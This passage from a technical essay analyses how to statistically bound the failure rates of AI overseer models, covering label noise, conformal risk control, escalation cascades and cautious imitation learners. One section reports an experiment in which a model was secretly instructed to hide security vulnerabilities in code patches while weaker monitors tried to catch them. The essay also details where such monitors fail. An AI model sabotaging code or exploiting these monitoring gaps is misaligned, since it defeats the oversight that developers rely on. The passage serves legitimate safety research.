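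This condition fails when people change the work they give the AI system. If the cases on which Model A makes its costly error become 100 times as common, its tail probability rises to 1 in 1,000, and nobody could detect the rise from the old labels. In Kaur's extreme case, every failure lies in a region that the test almost never reaches but later use almost always does, so a test with no failures places no limit on the later failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini saw this problem with ordinary software. The same operating system was far more reliable at some sites than at others, and nobody knew how to convert one site's reliability figure into another's.

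Test cases may also be too similar. Developers often produce them from templates, and a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others. The formula for the effective size of a panel of correlated judges also works for cases from the same template. With ten cases per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300,000 labels provide about as much information as 158,000 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

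What counts as a case can be similarly unclear. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave 4 harmful results on 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. As Kaur points out, users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

A bound also applies to only one fixed model. If developers retrain the overseer model to fix a failure, they need fresh labels, because retraining may introduce new errors. Using the same labels to pick the best of many versions and to certify it causes a related problem, because the winner may have done well on those labels by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) therefore uses separate examples to write prompts for an AI judge and to certify it, and keeps a third set for the final test. Escalation thresholds need similar care, and Jung,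 Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set theirs with an exact binomial bound on 500 labels. Training another system against the overseer model undermines the bound more seriously, because that system then influences which cases the overseer model judges.

### Mistakes in the labels

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose instead that tired or careless labellers record a costly disagreement by mistake in 1 case in 1,000. A test of Model A on 300,000 cases would then produce about 303 recorded failures, of which 3 are real. The upper bound would be about 1 in 900, and adding more cases would not bring it below 1 in 1,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem in content moderation, where 0.1% of items break a rule and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half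 of the recorded violations false.

Developers can try to subtract the false alarms. If f is the false-alarm rate, r the share of real failures that labellers catch and m the measured rate, then m = rε + f(1 − ε). Solving for ε gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes among its methods for correcting judges' errors:

ε = (m − f) / (r − f).

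The correction is exact when all three rates are known exactly. For Model A, though, it depends on a difference of only 0.00001 between a measured rate of 0.00101 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. In a sample of 300,000, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.00006, so the estimate would come out negative about four times in ten. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that such results are meaningless as rates. Reducing the standard error to a third of ε would take about 91 million labels, even if the developer already knew f exactly.

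Having a second person check only the 303 recorded failures takes much less work. If that person makes mistakes independently and just as rarely, fewer than one false alarm is likely to remain. This check can't find failures that the first labeller missed, because finding those would mean relabelling the other 299,700 cases. If labellers catch only a share r of real failures, a test of n cases with no recorded failures bounds the failure rate at 3/(rn). In Anthropic's coding study, testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If labellers caught the same share of failures, showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 would take 2.2 million labels with no recorded failures.

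People become less attentive when what they are looking for is rare. In the experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the target cases when those cases were less common. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced the errors. But in one condition, where only 10% of cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of them and larger groups did worse.

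Group labelling depends on people making different mistakes. If three labellers each err on 1 case in 1,000 independently, their majority errs on about 3 in a million, which would be good enough to measure Model A. But if 1% of their errors fall on cases that most people would misread, those cases alone make the majority wrong about once in 100,000. Butler and Finelli faced the same difficulty with redundant programs that vote on an answer. Showing that two programs rarely fail together takes as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written programs ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini offer the explanation that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input makes another's more likely, and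 this applies to people too.

Experts with more time can correct slips and settle questions that have a definite answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous labels, and found that leading models still failed some elementary maths problems, which the faulty labels had hidden. Expert labelling can't remove a mistake that the experts share. Where competent experts disagree on the verdict, as HealthBench's physicians often did, the developer has to decide whose verdict counts before it can measure an error rate.

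The developer also cannot use a second AI judge to do the labelling without checking it against people. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the judge flagged nothing. When there are no flags, the correction formula returns zero or less.

### Costs with no upper limit

A bound on the tail probability limits the average loss and CVaR only if costs have a ceiling, and no sample can supply one.

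To see why, suppose we change any distribution of costs so that 1 case in 100n costs M. A sample of n cases will miss the change about 99% of the time, but the change adds roughly M/(100n) to the average. When the sample misses it, the developer calculates the same bound as before, and a large enough M makes any finite bound false. CVaR is never lower than the average, so it can't be bounded this way either.

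If no disagreement can cause a loss greater than M, a test of n labeled cases that finds no costly disagreements limits their contribution to the average loss to about 3M/n. With M = 100,000 and 300,000 labels, they could still add 1 to the average loss. Model B, which makes only small errors, has an average loss of 0.05, one-twentieth of that. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would take 6 million labels, again with no costly disagreements. The same contribution counts 100 times as much in CVaR over the worst 1% of cases.

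*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) contrasts tightly bounded rewards, where a sample average soon gets close to the true average, with catastrophic failures. In its example, one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of safe driving for a car company. The company would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles before it could be reasonably confident that releasing it was worthwhile.

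An upper limit on the cost of a disagreement has to come from outside the sample. A spending limit, or permissions that stop an agent from deleting backups, could provide one. Alternatively, a developer can assume a shape for the tail of the cost distribution and extrapolate beyond the largest cost observed, but the estimate then depends on that assumption.

### Choosing which cases to label

Random sampling spends nearly every label on a case where failure was very unlikely. Importance sampling draws cases from another distribution, Q, that favours suspicious ones, and then weights the results to undo the bias. If F(x) is 1 for a costly disagreement and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

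ε̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

This gives the right answer on average, provided that Q can produce every case where a costly disagreement is possible under D. Stratified sampling is a simpler version in which the developer divides the cases into groups and decides how many to label in each.

Suppose a screen flags 1% of cases as risky, and the developer can use 10,000 labels to test Model A. Labeling 10,000 cases chosen at random would find 0.1 costly disagreements on average. The developer instead labels 9,000 flagged cases and 1,000 unflagged ones. The results depend on how many of Model A's costly disagreements are among the flagged cases.

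| | Screen flags 90% of them | Screen flags 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Expected among 9,000 flagged cases | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected among 1,000 unflagged cases | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Average estimate when the unflagged sample is clean | 9 in a million | 1 in a million |
| True rate | 10 in a million | 10 in a million |

With the good screen, 10,000 labels give a useful estimate of the failure rate, whereas a random test would usually find no failures. With the poor screen, the estimate is about ten times too low in 99% of tests. In the other 1%, a single failure among the unflagged cases raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but the developer will run only one.

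The developer can't tell from the labels which screen it has. If 1,000 labeled unflagged cases contain no failures, the developer can bound the failure rate among unflagged cases at 3 in 1,000, so the overall bound is no better than that. Lowering the overall bound to 1 in 100,000 would again take about 300,000 labels from the unflagged group, or some independent reason to trust the screen.

Uesato and colleagues tested importance sampling on a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts. They trained a predictor of failure on earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. They then sampled starting positions in proportion to the square root of the predicted probability of failure, which minimises the variance of the estimate when the predictions are correct. They needed 15,000 attempts to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random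 testing needed 510,000. In a driving simulator, they needed 14 times fewer attempts than random testing. They could check these results because the simulator detected every fall automatically, and they had measured the true rate with 20 million random attempts. They warn that if the predictor gives some kinds of failure too low a probability, a limited sample will often underestimate the risk.

Earlier, less accurate versions of an overseer model could provide a predictor in the same way, if they fail on similar cases. Concentrating on suspicious cases would also make real failures more common in the labellers' queue, which should help labellers notice more of them. But *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* points out that suspicious cases may be harder to judge, so the labellers' error rate measured on ordinary cases could be wrong for them.

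Developers can reduce the number of labels they need by testing only dangerous cases, if they have a supply of them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* calculates its bound this way, from the share of malicious examples that the judge misses. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and that a costly disagreement can happen only when the overseer model approves a dangerous action. If the model catches all of 299 dangerous actions, then with 95% confidence its miss rate is at most 1%, and the probability of a costly disagreement is at most 1 in 100,000. Reaching the same bound by testing ordinary actions would take about 300,000 labels, but finding 299 dangerous actions in ordinary traffic would mean looking through about 299,000 cases. Developers can write the examples themselves, as OpenAI did for its safety tests, but the bound then applies only to dangerous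 actions like the ones they thought of.

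## Can the model hand uncertain cases back to a human with a guarantee?

In selective prediction, an overseer model gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold and escalates other cases to a stronger model or a person. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining verdicts more reliable, but it lowers coverage, the share of cases that the model decides itself. With a few hundred human labels, a developer can set the threshold so that the model seldom disagrees with people on the cases it decides, but limiting the harm from those disagreements takes far more labels.

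### How *Trust or Escalate* sets its threshold

Jung and colleagues developed their method for AI judges that choose the better of two answers. Let c(x) be the judge's confidence in case x, λ the threshold, and r the disagreement rate that the developer will accept. The method chooses λ so that

P(S(x) = H(x) | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − r,

where H(x) is the majority verdict of the human annotators. The choice depends on a random sample of labels, which may be misleading, so the guarantee itself holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

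Any confidence score will do for the proof, but a poor one forces the judge to escalate more cases. The scores that judges produce by default are poor. On AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers, the probability that GPT-4 gave its own verdict differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of 21.7 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. Jung and colleagues replaced this score with one they call Simulated Annotators. They show the judge five labelled examples from one annotator and have it predict the verdict on the new case, then repeat this with examples from four other annotators. If p_j(y | x) is the probability of verdict y after the examples from annotator j, the confidence is

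c(x) = max over y of (1/5) Σ p_j(y | x).

This reduced the average gap to 9.5 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over several prompts, because the gap was only 11.3 points even when the examples had random labels.

The developer then needs a calibration set, usually 500 human-labelled cases in these experiments. Starting from the highest threshold, the developer counts the cases above it and the disagreements among them, then calculates an exact binomial upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The developer repeats this at successively lower thresholds until the bound exceeds r, then keeps the last threshold before that.

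Suppose r and δ are both 10%. At one threshold, 200 calibration cases qualify and the judge disagrees with people on 13 of them, so the upper bound is about 9.3% and the threshold passes. The next threshold adds 60 cases and 7 disagreements. The observed rate is 7.7%, but the bound is now about 10.3%, so the developer goes back to the previous threshold. Testing in a fixed order avoids a correction for trying many thresholds. The method can choose a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above r only if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the probability of that is at most δ.

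A cascade extends the method to several judges. The cheapest judge goes first, each later judge sees only the cases that the earlier ones declined, and a person decides the cases that every judge declines. The developer calibrates each judge's threshold on the cases that reach that judge and, with three judges, allows each a third of δ. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed r if no judge's rate does.

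Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on two sets of chatbot answers. They randomly split each set into calibration and test cases 1,000 times, with δ set to 10%.

| Test set | Target agreement | GPT-4's agreement when it decides everything | Cases the cascade decided | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 79% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
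| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 79% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 63% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The success rates were just above the promised 90%. Simpler rules did much worse. Accepting GPT-4's judgment on every TL;DR case where its stated confidence was at least 90% met the target in 42% of trials. Choosing the threshold from the observed disagreement rate, rather than from an upper bound on that rate, met it in 47.5%.

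Using weak judges reduces coverage, but the guarantee still holds. A cascade without GPT-4 met an 80% target on Chatbot Arena in about 91% of trials. It decided 68.3% of cases and cost about an eighth as much as having GPT-4 judge every case.

### What the guarantee allows

The guarantee counts every disagreement equally, so it can restrict a model that makes only minor errors while leaving a more dangerous one unrestricted. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% disagreement rate for Model A and Model B, the hypothetical overseer models from earlier. Model A disagrees with the overseer on 2% of cases, so 500 labels will typically contain about 10 disagreements, giving an upper bound of about 3%. The method would therefore let it decide every case, including the 1 in 100,000 on which its error causes a loss of 100,000. Model B makes only minor errors, but on 5% of cases. Its bound would be about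 6.5%, so it would have to escalate some cases.

A developer could instead count only serious disagreements. The proof would still hold, but the developer would again need about 300,000 labelled cases above the threshold, with no serious disagreements among them, to show that such disagreements make up at most 1 in 100,000 of the cases the model decides.

The guarantee is also an average over all the cases the judge decides. A judge can meet a 10% error limit and still be wrong every time on one kind of case, as long as that kind makes up less than a tenth of its decisions. If people later send it more of those cases, the old calibration set no longer represents the cases it receives.

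Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on answers from one group of AI systems and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met each target from 70% to 90% in more than nine out of ten trials, although at the 90% target it decided only 31.8% of cases. The result is encouraging for ordinary changes of AI system, but none of those systems had been trained to exploit the judge.

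### Limiting the average cost

Conformal risk control, a framework introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, can take account of cost. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, restate its rule. Applied to an overseer model, it works as follows. Let Cᵢ(λ) be the cost of calibration case i if the model uses threshold λ, counting an escalated case as zero, and let M be the largest possible cost. The developer chooses the lowest threshold for which

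(C₁(λ) + … + Cₙ(λ) + M) / (n + 1) ≤ r,

where r is now a limit on average cost. The expected cost of a new case is then at most r.

The extra M stands for the new case, whose loss is not yet known. If the new case and the calibration cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss is the average over all n + 1. The proof also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case, which holds here because escalating a case can only replace its loss with zero.

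The expectation is taken over calibration sets as well as new cases. Jung and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, which holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. A method that controls only the expected loss may exceed the limit on many calibration sets, as long as it stays far enough below the limit on the others.

With a maximum cost of 100,000, the M term dominates. Even if every cost in the calibration set is zero, limiting the average to 1 takes 100,000 labels, and limiting it to 0.05, Model B's average, takes 2 million. With 10,000 labels, M alone contributes about 10 to the left-hand side, so no threshold can meet a limit of 1 and the method is safe only because the model escalates every case.

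### Limiting the cost of the worst cases

Researchers have extended these methods to tail measures such as CVaR. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, start from the whole distribution of costs. Let F(z) be the probability that a case costs at most z. Their method sorts the n observed costs and uses a statistical test to construct a lower limit on F that, with probability at least 1 − δ, holds at every z simultaneously. A lower F means higher costs, so anything calculated from this limit overstates the true risk. This applies to every measure of the form

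R = ∫ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp,

where F⁻¹(p) is the cost at quantile p and ψ is a set of non-negative weights that integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight evenly on the top 1% gives CVaR over the worst 1%.

The result assumes that the draws are independent and come from one distribution, but it assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. Because the bound on F holds at every value at once, a developer can choose the measure after seeing the results, without new labels. The developer can also use the same labels to compare m models by computing each model's bound with δ/m in place of δ.

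The method has no data beyond the largest observed cost, so it has to assume that any cost beyond that point is the maximum. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, it must allow for a probability of at least 3 in 10,000 that a cost falls there. If the maximum is 100,000, the bound on CVaR over the worst 1% is at least 3,000, even when every observed cost is small. Model A's true CVaR is about 101, so the bound is valid but of little help in deciding whether to use the model.

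Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, obtained tighter bounds and applied them to a language model overseen by an automatic scorer. For each of n prompts, the language model produces a set of answers, and people rate how harmful each one is. The automatic scorer rates them too. For any threshold λ, the method keeps the answers that the scorer rates below λ and records the worst human rating among them. It then estimates the CVaR of these worst ratings and adds a margin for sampling error:

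upper bound = estimated CVaR + z σ̂/√n,

where σ̂ measures the spread of the estimate and z comes from the normal distribution (1.64 for 95% confidence). The method raises λ for as long as the bound stays within the limit.

Once deployed, the language model generates answers until one scores below λ. No human needs to rate the new answers, and the guarantee holds however much the scorer disagrees with people. A bad scorer makes the system slower, because λ has to be lower and more answers fail. If one answer in five passes, the system needs five attempts on average.

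Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, using 60% of the prompts for calibration. Measured CVaR stayed within the limit for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases. The new method also came closer to the limit than two older ones, so it rejected fewer answers. However, the "human" ratings came from a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, not from people, and the scorers were versions of the same classifier retrained on biased data. When the correlation between the two sets of ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.78, the number of attempts fell, as expected.

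The paper's main theorem holds only in the limit as the number of prompts grows, although the introduction describes the guarantees as finite-sample. This matters a lot when serious errors are rare. Suppose a developer uses the formula on 6,000 cases judged by Model A. There is a 94% chance that none of them contains a serious error. If none does, the worst 1% of the sample consists entirely of errors with a loss of 1, so the estimated CVaR is 1, the spread is zero and the upper bound is also 1, even though the true CVaR is about 101.

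Model A's costs take only a few distinct values, which violates the theorem's assumption of a continuous distribution, but adding a little random noise to them would hardly change the result. The theorem also assumes that ratings have a maximum, but its formula doesn't use that maximum. This makes the bound tighter than the one from Snell and colleagues, but it is also why the bound can miss a rare disaster.

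Shi and colleagues try to keep the bound tight with a limited sample. Their method sorts the calibration costs, which divide the range from the lowest possible cost to the highest into n + 1 intervals. If m new cases come from the same distribution, every way of splitting them among the intervals is equally likely. For each split, the method sets each new case's cost to the top of its interval and calculates the CVaR. The upper bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these results. It applies to the costs of the next m cases, whereas the other two methods bound the risk for the whole distribution.

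They compared the three methods on finding tumours in images, listing the objects in photographs and recognising emotions in text. The loss for each case was the share of true items that the model missed, and the limit on CVaR over the worst 20% was 0.4. With 200 calibration cases and a promised success rate of 90%, the method of Chen and colleagues kept within the limit in only about 84% of 1,000 trials on each task. Some of that shortfall may arise because the test measured risk on 500 new cases, while the theorem concerns the whole distribution. The method of Snell and colleagues succeeded in every trial but was very conservative, suggesting an average of 6.8 objects per photograph. The new method succeeded in 93% to 96% of trials and suggested an average of 3.3 objects.

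None of these costs was rare or extreme, since a model can't miss more than all the items in an image. For an overseer model, the highest interval is the problem, because it extends from the largest calibration cost up to M. The probability that at least one of the next m cases falls there is

m / (n + m).

In a batch of 10,000 model verdicts, a single case in the highest interval raises the bound on CVaR over the worst 1% to at least 1,000. Ruling out such a case with 90% confidence takes 90,000 human labels, or nine per verdict. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software that has never failed gives the same ratio.

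### Adjusting the caution during use

The methods so far fix a threshold before the model starts work. Calibrated Collective Oversight, which Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, designed for AI agents, adjusts its caution after every action instead. At each step, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U(a). One action, a₀, is a conservative baseline, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several weaker overseer models also score every action, with qᵢ(a) as the score from overseer i. The penalty for an action is the total distance between its scores and the baseline's:

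Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

The system chooses the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), and takes the baseline if there is a tie. Suppose a software patch has a utility of 0.9, the baseline has 0.3, and each of ten overseers scores the patch 0.2 below the baseline. Δ is then 10 × 0.2 = 2 for the patch, so the system accepts the patch if λ is below 0.3 and otherwise takes the baseline. Because Δ uses absolute values, an action that every overseer considers safer than the baseline also receives a penalty.

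After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − r).

Here r is the target loss rate and η sets the size of the steps. A failure makes the system more cautious, and a safe action makes it slightly less so. Let λ₀ be the starting value and λ̄ the level at which the system always chooses the baseline. The average loss over the first T actions is then at most

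r + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T.

In the proof, adding up the updates shows that the average loss equals r plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. Once λ reaches λ̄, the system takes only baseline actions, which incur no loss, so λ can't rise more than one step above λ̄. The proof makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so an adversary could choose them. It does assume that the baseline is always safe, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that someone observes the loss after each action.

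Overman and Bayati tested the system on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue. For about half the issues, it had secret instructions to hide a security vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was the baseline. Ten overseers, all instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

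| Setting | Accepted patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rate followed the target closely, but the overseers weren't very good at telling the patches apart. At a 5% target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than it would have by always choosing the baseline. It coped well with change in a separate test, where the share of sabotaged issues jumped from 20% to 80%. At a 5% target, its failure rate in that period was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for an adaptive majority vote among the overseers.

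In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game with ethical choices, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as without oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations in this test, so the losses used to adjust λ were an AI judge's verdicts.

The update rule makes the target almost a budget for failures. At a 5% target, 19 safe actions cancel the extra caution from one failure, so the system keeps relaxing until another failure occurs. This is acceptable for minor violations, but the correction would come only after a catastrophe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside monitoring of individual actions. The formula supports this. If the maximum cost is 100,000, limiting the average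 cost to 0.05 means setting r to 5 in 10 million. Even if λ starts at λ̄, the second term in the bound takes 2 million actions to fall to that level.

A further result concerns errors in the overseers' scores. Suppose each score differs from an ideal score by at most σᵢ for every action in every situation, and let σ be the sum of these limits. The penalty is then within 2σ of its ideal value. If B is the largest utility advantage that any action has over the baseline, and every harmful action has an ideal penalty of at least κ, the system avoids all harmful actions once

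λ ≥ B / (κ − 2σ), provided that κ > 2σ.

With ten overseers, an ideal penalty of 3 and errors of at most 0.1 each, σ is 1 and the required λ is three times what it would be without errors. The result takes the σᵢ as given, but each is a worst-case guarantee for a learned overseer model, which developers don't know how to obtain. If we know only that scores lie between 0 and 1, each error could be as large as 1. Then 2σ is 20, twice the largest penalty ten overseers could produce, and the result gives no guarantee.

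The bound on average loss doesn't depend on the σᵢ, but it requires every harmful action to have a nonzero penalty. If all the overseers mistakenly give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop it. The system would raise λ after each failure, which would block useful actions while still allowing the harmful one.

### Confident errors and the human's workload

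An error that the model makes with high confidence never reaches a person. With Simulated Annotators, a correct GPT-4 verdict on AlpacaEval had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 72% of pairs, so in more than a quarter of pairs the wrong verdict's confidence was at least as high. Systematic errors are especially likely to go unreviewed because the five simulated annotators are all the same model. If the model misunderstands a command, it will probably misunderstand it after each set of examples, and the agreement between its answers will raise the confidence score. Researchers have developed an alternative for imitators, which is to ask the human whenever several models that fit the past data disagree about a case.

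People can also check a random sample of the cases the model decided, which is a good way to find common errors. But a 1% sample of ten million verdicts would include only about one of Model A's 100 or so harmful errors, and people would probably find it after the damage was done.

A threshold could instead depend on the stakes. If a wrong approval is 100,000 times as bad as having a human review the case, the model should decide alone only when its probability of error is below 1 in 100,000. Confidence scores are far too imprecise for this. GPT-4's were off by 9.5 percentage points on average even after the improvement. For actions such as deleting a production database, escalating every case is safer, however confident the model is. The developer then needs a reliable way to recognise those actions, which is usually easier than judging them.

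Escalation can use up the time that the overseer model was supposed to save. At the 90% target on TL;DR, the cascade left 44.3% of cases undecided. With ten million cases, reviewing the undecided ones for one minute each would take one person about 37 years of full-time work. In an earlier version of the SWE-bench experiment, where 30% of issues had a sabotaged patch and the baseline was to defer, the system deferred on 66.5% of issues at a 5% target. At least a third of all issues were therefore unsabotaged but still went to a person. Relaxing the target to 20% cut deferrals to 21.1%, but it also reduced the share of sabotage attempts stopped from 79% to a third.

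The cases that people receive are also harder than average. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 Chatbot Arena cases. An individual's verdict differed from the majority 9.8% of the time on cases that the cascade decided, but 18.5% of the time on those it escalated. The cascade was allowed to disagree with the majority at most 10% of the time, so a single reviewer would have been less reliable on the escalated cases than the cascade had to be on the cases it decided. Conformal risk control assigns zero loss to an escalated case, which is accurate only if the person who receives it gives the verdict that the developer takes as the standard. A panel would come closer to that standard but require several times the labour. A single busy reviewer may do even worse, as suggested by the Claude Code users who approve more than nine in ten permission prompts.

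## Can an imitator be kept from actions its overseer would never take?

A confidence threshold does not stop an imitator's confident errors. Some researchers have therefore studied imitators that keep many hypotheses about the overseer and ask for help whenever those hypotheses disagree. Such an imitator can be proven to almost never take an action that the overseer would never take. The proofs assume that one of the hypotheses is correct, and the imitator may have to ask for help an enormous number of times.

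### Learners that never guess

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a learner that may reply "I don't know" and then see the correct answer. Any inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure over the whole run must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also be limited. Both requirements apply to any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a reference distribution. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as the special case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite and the penalty for an "I don't know" reply is finite.

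If the overseer always gives the same answer to the same case and the list of hypotheses is finite, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If these hypotheses all agree on a new case, the learner gives their answer. If they disagree, it asks the overseer and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. It never discards the true hypothesis, so a unanimous answer is always correct. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions.

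This can greatly reduce the number of questions the learner has to ask. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 regulars, there are about a million possible groups of customers but only 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 379 questions to predict every fight.

Rare dangers are much harder to avoid. Suppose an overseer would refuse one command out of a million and approve all the others. Any command the learner hasn't seen could be the dangerous one, so a learner that must never make a mistake may have to ask 999,999 times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, use a problem of this kind to show how many more questions a learner needs when no mistakes are allowed. A learner allowed one mistake needs no questions, because it can approve everything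 until it is wrong, but its mistake is then to approve the command the overseer would have refused.

They also show how the number of questions falls for any finite list of hypotheses if the learner may make a few mistakes. For a million hypotheses, their limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | about 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

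When one mistake can be catastrophic, only the first row is of any use.

A learner has to ask more questions when its overseer's answers to the same case vary. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many flips it takes to estimate how often a coin comes up heads, and it applies equally to how often a person approves the same case. By this formula, the learner has to ask about 18,400 times to be within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

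### Acting on the lowest estimate

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for overseers whose choices vary. Earlier proofs about imitation had assumed an environment that restarts, where, for example, a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. Their imitator learns during a single run, and the overseer's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far.

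The imitator starts with a finite or infinite list of hypotheses about the overseer, whom the paper calls the demonstrator. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, which the imitator updates whenever the overseer acts. The imitator then ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and forms a leading group. A hypothesis belongs to this group if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The developer chooses α, which is unrelated to the α in CVaR. A smaller α admits more hypotheses.

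For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the overseer, who then chooses the action. Suppose one leading hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the overseer would approve a command and another gives 60%. The imitator approves with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. If a third leading hypothesis gives approval zero probability, the imitator can't approve the command without asking.

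Let w be the prior probability of the true hypothesis, |A| the number of possible actions and θᵢ the probability that the imitator asks at decision i. Let E be the event that the true hypothesis stays in the leading group at every decision. Cohen and colleagues prove that

P(E) ≥ 1 − α/w

and that the expected sum of θᵢ³ over all decisions, however many there are, is at most

K = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

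The second result means that questions become rarer over time, although they may never stop completely.

Their theorem on unlikely events also requires fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the overseer reacts differently to an action because the imitator chose it. Let B be any bad event that can happen within the first T decisions, P_H(B) its probability if the overseer makes every decision, and P_I the probability when the imitator is running. Then

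P_I(B and E) ≤ T²K / ( log[T²K / (27 P_H(B))] − 3 log log[1 + T^(2/3) K^(1/3) / (3 P_H(B)^(1/3))] )³.

This bound approaches zero as P_H(B) does, though very slowly. The theorem limits only the probability that B and E both happen, so to limit the probability of B alone, we have to add the chance that E fails, which is at most α/w.

The guarantee is strongest for actions the overseer would never take. While the true hypothesis is in the leading group, the group's lowest estimate for an action can't exceed the true probability. The imitator therefore never takes an action with true probability zero while E holds. If α is w/100,000, the probability that the imitator takes such an action at any point in its run is at most 1 in 100,000. A test on 300,000 labelled cases with no failures gives the same figure for each case, not for the whole run.

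The result is much weaker for actions that the overseer would take only rarely. Suppose the first of the two hypotheses above is true, so the overseer refuses the command 10% of the time. The imitator refuses in 10% of cases itself and passes another 30% to the overseer, who refuses 10% of those, so the total is 13%. At each decision, an action's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1 + θᵢ, which is never more than 2. Over T decisions, P_I(B and E) is therefore at most 2^T times P_H(B), or 1,024 times for ten decisions.

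The theorem improves on this simple bound only over extremely long runs. With two possible actions, a true hypothesis with a prior probability of one half, and α = 1/200 (so that E fails at most 1% of the time), K is 960 million. For a run of 1,000 decisions, the theorem's bound then falls below 1 only if the overseer's probability of causing B is below about 1 in 10^42,800. For the simple bound, the threshold is about 1 in 10^301. The theorem's bound becomes tighter than the simple one only after about three billion decisions.

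The limit on questions is also loose. With the same settings, it allows the imitator to ask at nearly all of the first billion decisions. After a trillion decisions, it still allows questions on about 10% of them. Cutting the chance that E fails from 1% to 1 in 100,000 would multiply K by a billion.

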